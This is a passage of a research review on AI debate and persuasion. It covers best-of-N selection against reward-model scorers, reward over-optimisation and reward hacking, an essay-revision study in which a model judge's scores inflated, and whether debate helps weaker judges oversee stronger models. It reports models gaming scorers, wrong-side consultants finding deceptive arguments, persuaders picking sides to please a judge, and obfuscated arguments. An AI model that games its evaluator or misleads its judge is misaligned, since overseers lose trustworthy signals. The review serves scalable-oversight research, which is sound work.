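Here n is the number of drafts, KL is the divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

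The curve is flat near its peak and falls slowly because d grows so slowly with n. If the peak were at 1,000 drafts, best-of-16 would already achieve 80% of the largest possible gain, and losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion drafts. On this curve, a persuader that chooses among sixteen drafts runs little risk of losing its gain unless its scorer is so poor that the peak comes much earlier.

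Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores partly to random error, as in the simple model above, and the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to replies unlike any in the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer may learn from ordinary replies that longer ones are better, and then overrate extremely long ones. Larger scorers and more training data both reduced the problem. When a larger model wrote the replies, selection helped less, as in Khan and colleagues' tournament, but the gold score peaked after about the same amount of selection.

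The gold model is a weak substitute for people. It may share errors with the smaller scorers, which are the same kind of model, and selection that exploits a shared error looks like real improvement. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the formula might fail for stronger models. A 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, still treats the curve as a foundation of the field. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a companion formula, which Gao and colleagues had fitted to training results, also describes win rates with GPT-4 as judge. Persuasion experiments also measure win rates, but this study used GPT-4 in place of human judges.

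### Selecting less aggressively

Work from 2025 and 2026 offers several remedies, all of which accept a lower score in the hope of a better argument. They make sense when the scorer stands in for a different judge, but not when the persuader only needs the scorer's approval.

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer drafts. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculate the best N from a sample of replies whose score and true quality are both known. They argue that quality has at most one turning point as N grows, which would make the search easy. Gui and colleagues' theorem guarantees a single peak only if Q itself has one. Their procedure checks the top-scoring replies in one half of the data, limits N if those replies are poor, and tests the limit on the other half. Compared with always using 32 replies, it raised correctness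 by 0.85 percentage points on average, and by 9.2 points in the six combinations where the top-scoring replies were poor.

Yano and colleagues' method works without known answers. Their program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores as they arrive, treats the higher one as the scores of right answers, estimates n* and stops drafting there. With a scorer that was especially prone to over-optimisation, this improved accuracy on the problems where more drafts did harm. The estimate is unreliable for small batches, so the program never stops before 32 drafts, which is the largest number any debater used in Khan and colleagues' tournament.

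Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues also tune, keeps all the drafts but does not always send the highest-scoring one. The chance of sending a draft is proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ at 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. The scores of the two drafts about Gorb were about 0.048 apart, so soft best-of-N would send the higher-scoring one only 51% of the time with λ at 1, and more than 99% of the time with λ at 100. In a simulation where the scorer was wrong about the top 5% of replies, the best λ gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 drafts onwards. The models were small, with 1.4 billion parameters for the writer.

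A selection rule can also penalise replies that stray from what the original model usually writes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that ordinary best-of-N can make poor use of the drafts and proposes a more pessimistic rule, which keeps the selected replies as a group close to the original model's. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative because it holds back good unusual replies along with bad ones. Instead, they train a small network to predict the scorer's internal response to typical replies. When the prediction for a reply is far off, the reply is probably untypical, and they subtract a penalty from its score.

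On school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at 512 drafts. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, very different from those used to train the network, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% without the penalty and from 18.5% to 11.0% with it. Choosing the most typical reply without using the scorer worked better, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 drafts. Using this scorer was evidently worse than using none on those tasks. The decline was also much steeper than in the example based on Gao and colleagues' curve.

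Preferring typical replies could weaken a persuader in a debate. If only one draft in sixteen quotes the line that settles the question, the quote makes that draft atypical, and a penalty on atypical drafts might remove the best argument in the batch. Nobody has tested this on persuaders.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its evaluator's rewards kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer to just 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. Selection can't benefit in the same way, because the persuader learns nothing from one question to the next. With selection, known answers can only help the operator choose N or the strength of a penalty.

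### Essays revised for a model evaluator

Retries can inflate a score even without a large batch of drafts. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite college application essays to raise their scores from a judge, which was the same model with different instructions. They started with 23 essays written by people. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, the author model rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. One set of runs used GPT-3.5 for both roles, and another used GPT-4.

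The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays by the same written criteria. Each version was scored by three people, and nobody saw two versions from the same series. For comparison, a fresh copy of the judge scored each version without seeing the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the people's, and after the last rewrite the people's scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The fresh copy of the model gave scores that stayed close to the people's, so the inflation came from taking part in the revisions, not simply from the model being a bad judge of essays. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both the people and the judge saw steady improvement. For depth, detail and style, the people saw either no further improvement or a decline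 after the first rewrite.

One published series of essay drafts is about a student who fails to bring a speaking team together. The judge asked for deeper reflection. The author model added two closing sentences about how the experience had shaped the student's view of leadership, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9, which looks like credit for following the judge's own advice. At the next step the author model returned essentially the same text, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7, so these drops must be mostly random error.

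Credit for following advice can't fully explain the inflation, because the inflation depended on what both models could see. The researchers let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from people's scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even when the judge saw all three. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history misread the criteria in the same way. Each setting had only 23 essays, so the lack of a significant gap may partly reflect too little data.

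GPT-4's scores were also too high, but less so, and human scores rose again in the later versions. This suggests that stronger models are less prone to the problem, though the comparison covers only two models. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest. In it, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash revised their work on coding and tool-use tasks after feedback from GPT-5. The feedback improved their results, but the results still declined after too many rounds. Because the study measured task success rather than an evaluator's opinion, it shows that long revision can harm newer models' work, but not that it inflates their scores.

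### From essays to contests

An applicant's essay gets a score by itself, while an argument in a debate has to beat another argument. If a judge overrates both sides equally, the inflation cancels out and the verdict stays the same. An opponent can also point out a flaw before the judge decides. This protects the verdict, but it doesn't improve the selection among candidate arguments, which happens before the opponent answers.

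Their procedure also lacks the features that caused the most harm in the essay experiment. A debater revises at most once in each round, and the scorer rates each revision without having seen the criticism or the earlier draft. The scorer is therefore more like Pan and colleagues' fresh copy of the judge than the judge that had followed the revisions. Sixteen drafts is also a small number compared with those used in research on over-optimisation.

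A persuader that keeps arguing with the same judge in one conversation is closer to the essay experiment, especially if both are the same model and see the same history. Each attempt answers the judge's last objection, and the judge may come to accept an argument that would not convince a reader who saw only the final version. This still raises the win rate against that judge. Giving the final argument to a fresh copy of the judge, without the conversation, would show how much of the success depends on the history. People would still have to read the argument, because the fresh copy would share any errors that come from the model itself.

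## Whether a stronger persuader helps or misleads the judge

A persuader that wins by exploiting a judge's errors leaves the judge worse informed. In a debate, though, an opponent can expose those errors before the verdict, so making both persuaders stronger might make the judge more accurate. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. True answers are easier to defend than false ones, at least before a judge who hears both sides.
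2. Searching for persuasive replies, by drafting many or by revising, widens that advantage.
3. Both sides search equally hard, so neither wins just by being the better persuader.

Elo ratings make the argument more exact. Khan and colleagues gave each persuader one rating for contests in which it defended the correct answer and another for contests in which it defended the wrong one. Call the difference between the two its truth advantage. When two copies of the same persuader debate each other,

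```
judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−truth advantage / 400))
```

A truth advantage of 0 means 50% accuracy, 100 points means 64%, and 200 points means 76%. The persuader's overall strength doesn't appear in the formula. If choosing the best of sixteen drafts adds 85 points to the persuader's ratings on both the correct and the wrong side, the judge's accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy rises only if the search helps the correct side more than the wrong one, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

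### Accuracy with and without an opponent

The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer when the persuader was GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen drafts, the strongest persuader that Khan and colleagues tested with human judges. The AI judge was also GPT-4-Turbo.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single consultant | 54% | 78% |
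| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

The last human figure comes from the annotators of QuALITY's hard questions. It is probably too low for this comparison, because Khan and colleagues filtered out the questions that unhurried annotators got wrong. Debate gave the model judge about 63% of the improvement it would have got from reading the story, while consultancy gave it only about 13%.

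To see how accuracy changes with the persuader's strength, the researchers had copies of each tournament persuader debate each other on 400 new questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when the persuaders had higher ratings. So did Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, although neither had scored the drafts. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the persuader got stronger. Best-of-N made consultants more persuasive whether their answer was right or wrong, but those with the wrong answer gained more.

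The human judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent matters so much. In 74% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, they had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, as in the case of Haron Gorka. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether it doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it. A better judge has the same difficulty. More capable model judges were hardly any more accurate than weaker ones in consultancy, but they were much more accurate in debate.

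### Why wrong consultants gained more

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones. Sampling many drafts lets a model arguing for the wrong answer find deceptive approaches it would rarely use in a single attempt, while a model arguing for the correct answer has less room to improve.

The consultants' room to improve may matter more than their deception. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) object that the judge in Khan and colleagues' study was too agreeable, siding with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If a judge agrees 90% of the time and is right 54% of the time, it must accept about 94% of the correct consultants and 86% of the wrong ones, which leaves the correct ones almost no room to improve.

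A made-up example shows how this alone can lower accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct consultants and 70% of wrong ones, which makes it 60% accurate. If best-of-N doubles the odds of success for both, the acceptance rate rises to about 95% for correct consultants and about 82% for wrong ones, and the judge's accuracy falls to 56%. Accuracy falls even though wrong consultants gained no more than correct ones, measured in odds.

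Selection may also have removed concessions. A scorer will rate a draft that concedes poorly, so with sixteen drafts, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer has a good chance of sending one that doesn't concede. That would raise the wrong side's win rate even if its other arguments were no better. Counting the concessions at each N would show how much of the fall in accuracy their removal explains.

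### Could concessions explain the result in debate?

Concessions can inflate accuracy in debate too. When Khan and colleagues gave the debater assigned the wrong answer a separate prompt with tips on deception, accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. If it conceded every time, the judge would score 100%, but only because the prompt had told the debater which answer was wrong, which nobody would know in advance in real use.

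The main experiment gave both sides the same prompt, apart from the assigned answer. Concessions may inflate the accuracy figures in general, but they are a poor explanation for why accuracy rose with persuasiveness. Persuaders that often concede get low ratings, so concessions should produce high accuracy at the bottom of the ranking, yet Khan and colleagues found the lowest accuracy there. Best-of-N should also remove some of the wrong debater's concessions, as in consultancy, which would lower accuracy as N grows.

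### Are true answers easier to defend?

The truth advantage in these debates was large, about 200 points for the strongest persuaders. But the judge got all its information from the debaters, and a program checked their quotations. Critics can reasonably ask whether the advantage came from this setup rather than from the truth itself.

Khan and colleagues' other experiments, which varied what GPT-4-Turbo debaters could show the judge, suggest that this matters a great deal. Without the quotation system, the judge's accuracy fell because the wrong side could lie more easily. When the judge saw only quotations, with no argument around them, accuracy was much higher than with both. In these debates, then, the correct side's advantage came from evidence, and persuasive writing reduced it.

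Before settling on hidden stories, Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which GPT-4 argued before a GPT-4 judge that had the same information. On nine of ten standard question sets, the judge did worse than a single model answering without a debate. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't benefit from GPT-4's debates either. The researchers thought Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments and suggested trying again with newer models.

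Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did so on a larger scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. (This is separate from the 2026 study of debate training on mathematics problems, which Kenton also led.) They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

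Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is an easy format to beat, since half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer and nobody contradicts them. A harder test is whether debate beats letting the judge answer alone. With a hidden article, it did for every judge except Gemma 7B. Without one, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate after a debate (p = 0.037).
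- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than without one.

The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most relevant, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but not too weak to judge them. Debate helped these judges slightly at best. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because models are trained far more on answering questions than on judging debates. Training them to judge debates might therefore help.

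In the same study, every debater had a higher rating when it defended the correct answer, even without hidden text, which supports the first premise more directly. Defending the correct answer can therefore be an advantage even when the debate doesn't help the judge, because a judge that can work out the answer alone doesn't need the arguments and may be distracted by them. The choice of wrong answer favoured the truth in this study, because it was picked at random from the incorrect options, whereas Khan and colleagues chose the most tempting one.

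Evidence from newer models is inconclusive. In the two 2026 experiments without hidden text, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate helped weak judges, while Carro and colleagues reported that it helped people but not weaker AI models. Hidden text therefore no longer seems necessary for debate to help, but the benefit appears to depend heavily on the judge and the subject.

### Arguing for what the model believes

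True answers might be easier to defend because the evidence favours them, or because a model argues better for what it believes. In the second case, a mistaken model would argue better for the wrong answer.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's beliefs affect its persuasiveness. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer, and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their view of each question five times and again in different words. They treated a stable answer as the model's belief and dropped every question on which any model wavered, which left 145. The models then debated each other on both sides of these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

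All four models had higher ratings when they defended the position they believed, including when they argued alone as consultants. But when GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for both sides, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

The judge's own views may explain why the better arguments lost more often. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached the same verdict on a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If models trained on similar material hold similar moral views, a debater defending its own belief will often be defending the judge's too, and may win for that reason alone. A better test would use questions on which the debater and the judge had given opposite answers beforehand.

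The study can't show whether sincere debaters lead judges to the truth, because its questions have no correct answers, but it gives a reason to be cautious about letting persuaders choose their side. When the researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the position that this judge would presumably like. A persuader that does this is adapting to the judge even before it writes its first draft.

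Kenton and colleagues looked at what happens when a persuader chooses the wrong answer. They assumed that Gemini 1.5 Pro would choose to defend whichever answer it gave when asked directly. That answer was correct for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden, and 71% of those with images. When the choice was wrong, the judge was right far more often if an opponent argued back than if the persuader argued alone. When the choice was right, the opponent made the judge slightly less accurate.

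### Does more searching widen the advantage?

Khan and colleagues found a greater truth advantage for persuaders with higher ratings, but this doesn't directly support this premise. The rated persuaders came from four different models, and the choice of model affected ratings more than the number of drafts did. The trend across all the persuaders therefore partly reflects differences between stronger and weaker models, and doesn't isolate the effect of having one model write more drafts.

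For GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, the judge's accuracy rose along with the win rate as the number of drafts (N) grew. Arnesen and colleagues nevertheless consider the trend ambiguous among persuaders at the level of GPT-4. The tournament was unlikely to resolve the ambiguity, because GPT-4-Turbo gained so little from extra drafts.

The trials with people also show no clear benefit from selection. In the first trial, two copies of GPT-4 debated without selection or criticism, and accuracy was already within the 86% to 92% range of all the trials with GPT-4 models. The questions differed between trials, so selection may still have helped, but any gain was too small to stand out.

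Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the best of four drafts, rather than using a single draft, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but didn't significantly change the judge's accuracy. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debater's own model, compare the four drafts with each other, whereas Khan and colleagues selected drafts using the judge's probabilities. Across models, stronger debaters did lead to more accurate verdicts when there was a hidden article, though less so than in Khan and colleagues' study. Without hidden text, neither ratings nor accuracy differed much between debaters.

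### What training adds

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win, rather than only selecting among their arguments. They report that the only earlier attempt to do this, in 2023, had not significantly improved judge accuracy. Like Khan and colleagues, they hid the text from the judge, and they used the same collection of stories. Their persuader was a small model, Llama 3 8B, and each side gave two speeches.

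The model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated copies of itself. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence at the end of the branches that followed it, and training made the higher-scoring speech of each pair more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts to make its confidence more accurate and to make it less agreeable. It didn't change while the debaters improved, and the debaters received no reward for leading it to the correct answer.

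The final debater beat the version that had only learned by imitation in 82.5% of contests, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. That increase is very unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻⁶), but it is small relative to the large gain in persuasiveness. An 82.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 269 Elo points, so accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point for every 67 Elo points of persuasiveness.

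This exchange rate may explain why Kenton and colleagues saw no effect from four drafts. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, four drafts gained GPT-4-Turbo about 61 points and sixteen gained it about 85. At the rate from the training experiment, those gains would raise accuracy by roughly 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues used 1,152 questions, so an accuracy near 75% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and they could easily have missed a gain of that size. The calculation is only a rough guide because it applies a rate from one model and judge to others, but it suggests that finding no measurable effect is weak evidence against the premise.

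After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, which should help a judge. Its win rates with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with its win rates with an untrained GPT-4o, so it hadn't simply learned the peculiarities of one judge.

### Training without an opponent

Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, with very different results. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before this training and about half the time after it, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend. By the end, the consultant quoted 70% less, although this change varied so much that it was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated those in its first. Its success with the trained judge also predicted its success with GPT-4o much less well, with a correlation of only 0.51.

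Flat accuracy here means that correct and wrong consultants gained about equally. If accuracy stayed at its 68% average, the judge's acceptance of correct consultants would have risen from about 54% to 68%, and its acceptance of wrong ones from about 18% to 32%. Neither rate was near 100%. This fits the suggestion that wrong consultants gained more in Khan and colleagues' experiment partly because the judge there already accepted nearly every correct one.

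To find out what the opponent contributes, the researchers compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, even though neither consultant could reply to the other. The judge was also as accurate after debates with one speech per side, which leave no opportunity for rebuttal, as after debates with two. The judge mostly benefited from comparing the evidence. Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because debaters expose each other's errors, which seems to have contributed little here. An opponent may also matter during training, because an empty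 or repetitive speech looks worse beside a well-supported one and so earns less reward.

But these were small debaters, and more capable ones may be better at rebuttal. They may also be better at obstructing the judge. Arnesen and colleagues mention the possibility of obfuscated arguments, a problem Barnes described in 2020, in which a debater draws out the debate with an argument so complicated that the judge can't find the flaw. If stronger persuaders learned to do this, the judge's accuracy could stop rising with persuasiveness or start to fall.

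### Can best-of-N stand in for training?

Khan and colleagues took their results as a sign that training models to win debates might make them more truthful. Kenton and colleagues were more pessimistic. Researchers use best-of-N as a proxy for training, and it did not improve accuracy in their experiments, so Kenton and colleagues called this a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. Both interpretations assume that training would have similar effects to best-of-N selection.

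In debate, the predictions have held up reasonably well. Selection and training both made the persuader more convincing, and where accuracy changed measurably, it rose. The gains were also closer in size than one might expect. Training raised the Llama debater's rating by 269 points, while selecting from sixteen drafts raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 214. GPT-4-Turbo gained far less from selection, so selecting from sixteen drafts by a strong model may correspond to only the first stage of training.

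For consultancy, results from best-of-N selection have predicted the effects of training less reliably. Judge accuracy fell with best-of-N in Khan and colleagues' experiment but stayed flat with training in Arnesen and colleagues'. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, training without a critic lowered accuracy. The judges, tasks and persuaders all differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from using selection instead of training.

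Selection also can't reproduce the habits that training instils. Best-of-16 can make a reply at most sixteen times as likely, whereas training can make a habit nearly constant, as it did with the Llama consultant's repetition. A best-of-N experiment with a moderate N can therefore miss a harmful strategy that is rare at first, or a useful one such as quoting far more of the story.

An experiment could test whether best-of-N sampling can substitute for training. Researchers would give one model sixteen drafts per argument, train a copy of it until it won equally often, and compare the judge's accuracy on the same questions. If accuracy matched in both debate and consultancy, they could use sampling in place of training with more confidence. A match at sixteen drafts still wouldn't show how longer training affects the judge's accuracy.

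### When only one side searches

The third premise is the easiest to violate. A developer's system might draft sixteen defences of its answer while the critic gets one attempt, or the two sides might use models of different strength. The persuader's overall strength then no longer cancels out, and the formula becomes

```
accuracy when only the wrong side searches
    = 1 / (1 + 10^((gain from search − truth advantage) / 400))
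```

For GPT-4-Turbo, the truth advantage was about 200 points, and choosing the best of sixteen drafts added about 85. The judge's accuracy would fall from 76% to about 66% if only the wrong side had sixteen drafts, and rise to about 84% if only the correct side did. If search added 214 points, as it did for GPT-3.5-Turbo, giving it only to the wrong side would more than cancel a truth advantage of 200 and leave accuracy slightly below 50%. These estimates assume that search adds the same number of points whichever answer the persuader defends. That assumption may be wrong if the second premise is right.

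Khan and colleagues' tournament included many matches between persuaders of unequal strength. In every match between a persuader with sixteen drafts and one with fewer, the stronger persuader defended the wrong answer half the time. The researchers used such matches to fit the separate ratings for correct and wrong answers, but their figures for judge accuracy come from debates between equally strong persuaders. With no new debates, they could show whether a stronger persuader helps or misleads the judge by reporting how often the judge was right when the stronger persuader defended the correct answer and when it defended the wrong one.

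Consultancy is the extreme case, because one side searches for the most persuasive argument and the other never speaks. Consultancy results show that a judge can become less accurate as the persuader improves, but not how much opposition would prevent this. Arnesen and colleagues' comparison suggests that even an opponent who can't reply helps considerably, if it presents the evidence for the other answer. An opponent with a single draft might therefore protect the judge from most of the harm, unless that draft omits the quotation that would settle the question.

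## What the extra attempts cost

If both sides have to search equally hard for a debate to stay fair, the search has to be run for each debater. A three-round debate between two bo16 debaters needs 96 arguments and 96 scoring calls. The same debate between single-draft debaters needs 6 arguments and no scoring. Khan and colleagues' word-limit filter needed three candidates per argument, so the models wrote 288 candidates in the first case and 18 in the second.

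In the tournament, each debater played four matches of 582 debates, so a bo16 debater had to write about 335,000 candidates. The researchers stopped after four rounds instead of five, partly because they did not think a fifth was a good use of their budget for model calls.

### From calls to tokens

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, with a higher price for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose that the instructions and the transcript add 1,000 tokens to the 7,000-token story, and that a debater writes 400 tokens per candidate, about 130 for the argument and the rest in its private scratchpad. The scorer doesn't see the story, so suppose it reads only 1,000 tokens per call. One debate then comes to roughly this:

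| | Single draft | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates written | 18 | 288 |
| Scoring calls | 0 | 96 |
| Tokens read, without prompt reuse | 144,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Tokens read, with prompt reuse | 48,000 | 68,000 |
| Tokens written | 7,200 | 115,000 |

With prompt reuse, the computer processes a text once and keeps the result for later calls that begin with the same text. All 48 candidates for one argument start from the same prompt, so the debater's model has to process the story only once. This removes about 97% of the input processing in the best-of-16 debate, but the model still has to generate the same amount of text.

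If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, best-of-16 costs 16.5 times as much as a single draft without reuse. The ratio drops to 7.7 if reused tokens are free, and falls in between if they are discounted. The extra drafts are relatively cheap because the story is long. With a short prompt, almost all the cost comes from writing, so sixteen drafts cost about sixteen times as much as one.

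*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* reports timings for a simulated target with 14 billion parameters, which answered three yes/no questions after each turn. Reusing the prompt cut the tokens the target read for these questions from 7,335 to 2,500, and the time from 0.60 to 0.31 seconds. The target took 2.17 seconds to write its visible reply, which averaged only 78 tokens. A call to a separate judge model of the same size took 0.31 seconds, about a seventh as long.

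Scoring is therefore a small part of the cost when the scorer outputs only a letter or a number. It becomes a large part when the scorer's provider doesn't expose token probabilities, because the probability then has to be estimated from repeated votes. Eight votes per draft would take 768 scoring calls per debate instead of 96, and a reasoning model might write hundreds of tokens in each.

### Paying for fewer drafts

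Drawing three candidates for every argument is wasteful if most candidates meet the word limit. If 80% did, a debater would need 20 candidates on average to get 16 usable ones, but drawing three for each would produce 48. The debater could instead draw 16 and replace only the failures, but it would then have to wait for a second batch.

A persuader can also abandon weak drafts before finishing them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one such method, Speculative Rejection, which still tends to keep the high-scoring drafts. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tests another, in which the model itself estimates early on which draft will be best. This method matched ordinary best-of-N with less than twice the baseline compute, while ordinary best-of-N needed seven times the baseline, or ten times with a separate scoring model.

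Those tests used general benchmarks such as mathematics problems. Khan and colleagues' debaters write their scratchpad first, so a scorer that rates persuasiveness would have no argument to rate until most of the tokens had been written. Early stopping would probably save less computation with these debaters, unless the scorer can predict from the plan in the scratchpad which drafts will be weak.

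### Best-of-N and criticism on the same budget

To compare best-of-N with criticism fairly, Khan and colleagues count the calls to the models that write arguments and criticisms. A debater that uses both methods writes N drafts, C criticisms and N revisions:

```
calls per argument = 2 × N + C
```

By this count, bo4 c8 uses 16 calls, the same as bo16, and the researchers conclude that plain best-of-N is more effective. With GPT-4-Turbo as the persuader, bo16 ranked higher with all three judges. With Claude 2.1 as the persuader, bo16 ranked three places above bo4 c8 when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but one place below it when Claude 2.1 judged and three places below when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. The two versions of each model never played each other, so the comparison depends on how each did against other opponents.

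The formula leaves out scoring, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the bo16 and bo4 c8 debaters each need sixteen scores (for bo4 c8, four for drafts, eight for criticisms and four for revisions). The formula also leaves out length. A criticism of at most 150 words is about 200 tokens, half as long as a candidate argument with its scratchpad. But the critic has its own instructions and may have to process the story again. With prompt reuse and the token estimates above, these differences roughly cancel out, and the two debaters use about the same amount of compute.

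Counting the three candidates per argument makes the two methods unequal. Khan and colleagues set minimum and maximum lengths for arguments but not for criticisms, so presumably only the arguments needed spare candidates. If so, bo16 wrote 48 texts for each final argument and bo4 c8 only 32, or about 30% less computation. With as much computation as bo16, bo4 c8 could have had six drafts and six revisions instead of four of each. The extra attempts probably wouldn't have changed the result for GPT-4-Turbo, which gained little from either method, but the lower computation strengthens the case for criticism with Claude 2.1.

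### Waiting time

Two methods that cost the same can take very different amounts of time. A persuader with enough computing capacity can write all its drafts at once, so best-of-16 takes only as long as the slowest draft plus one scoring call. A revision has to wait for the criticism, which has to wait for a draft.

If an argument takes ten seconds to write and a criticism takes five, best-of-N takes about ten seconds per round and critique-and-refinement takes about 25, ignoring scoring time. More computers would not shorten the 25 seconds, and each further cycle of criticism and revision would add another 15.

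Waiting matters most when a person is judging. In Khan and colleagues' interactive trials, judges could comment after each round, so the system could not prepare the next round in advance. Each round typically took 30 to 60 seconds to generate. The judges earned $35 an hour, so the two waits in a three-round debate cost about $0.60 to $1.20 in judge pay. For debates without interaction, the researchers generated the whole transcript beforehand, so the judges did not have to wait.

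### Buying a stronger model instead

The choice of model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else in the tournament, so an operator should first ask what a better model would cost. Claude 2.1 with bo4 c8 beat single-draft GPT-4-Turbo in 55.4% of contests judged by GPT-4-Turbo, 52.4% of those judged by Claude 2.1 and 52.7% of those judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. By the estimates above, bo4 c8 costs four to five times as much as a single draft from the same model. A single GPT-4-Turbo draft was therefore the cheaper way to get nearly the same strength, unless GPT-4-Turbo's tokens cost at least four times as much as Claude 2.1's.

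Best-of-4 was better value. It put Claude 2.1 one place below single-draft GPT-4-Turbo in the three judges' combined ranking, for roughly twice the cost of a single draft. Even sixteen drafts did not make up for GPT-3.5-Turbo being a weaker model.

A stronger model doesn't always argue more persuasively. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models, some with reasoning switched on or off, try to persuade each other in pairs. On general-knowledge questions that the target had first answered correctly, the persuader argued for a particular wrong answer. Weaker targets accepted the wrong answer more often, but the persuader's ability made little difference. These targets could draw on their own knowledge, unlike judges who can't see the story. A stronger model probably helps more when the persuader has to find evidence that the judge lacks.

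### Longer private reasoning

Many current models already have a reasoning mode, so it may be attractive to spend the money on longer reasoning before a single reply. Those reasoning tokens also cost money, and a model that reasons for 4,000 tokens writes as much as ten of the 400-token candidates in the estimate above.

Zhao and colleagues found that letting the persuader reason privately lowered its persuasion rate by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 1.7 points for the small model Hunyuan-7B. They suspect that the reasoning sometimes put conflicting content into the message. That would make sense when the persuader has to defend a wrong answer, because careful reasoning may lead it to the right one.

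Sending the reasoning along with the message raised the persuasion rate by about 21 points on average, but most of the increase seems to come from the added length. In a separate comparison, the rate was 46.3% without the reasoning and 65.8% with it. It was 62.3% with meaningless padding of the same length instead, and 70.9% with the conclusion repeated over and over. A persuader couldn't use any of these methods under a word limit like Khan and colleagues'.

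Private planning did help in Khan and colleagues' debates. Adding a scratchpad to the prompt substantially raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, and for GPT-4-Turbo it helped more than any other prompt change tested. The instructions told the debater to list quotations it might use and gave it separate advice for each round. The difference may be that the scratchpad directed the model towards finding evidence and answering its opponent, while a general reasoning mode leaves it to reconsider which answer is right. Neither study compares reasoning with best-of-N at equal cost, so it is unclear which is more cost-effective.

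### When training becomes cheaper

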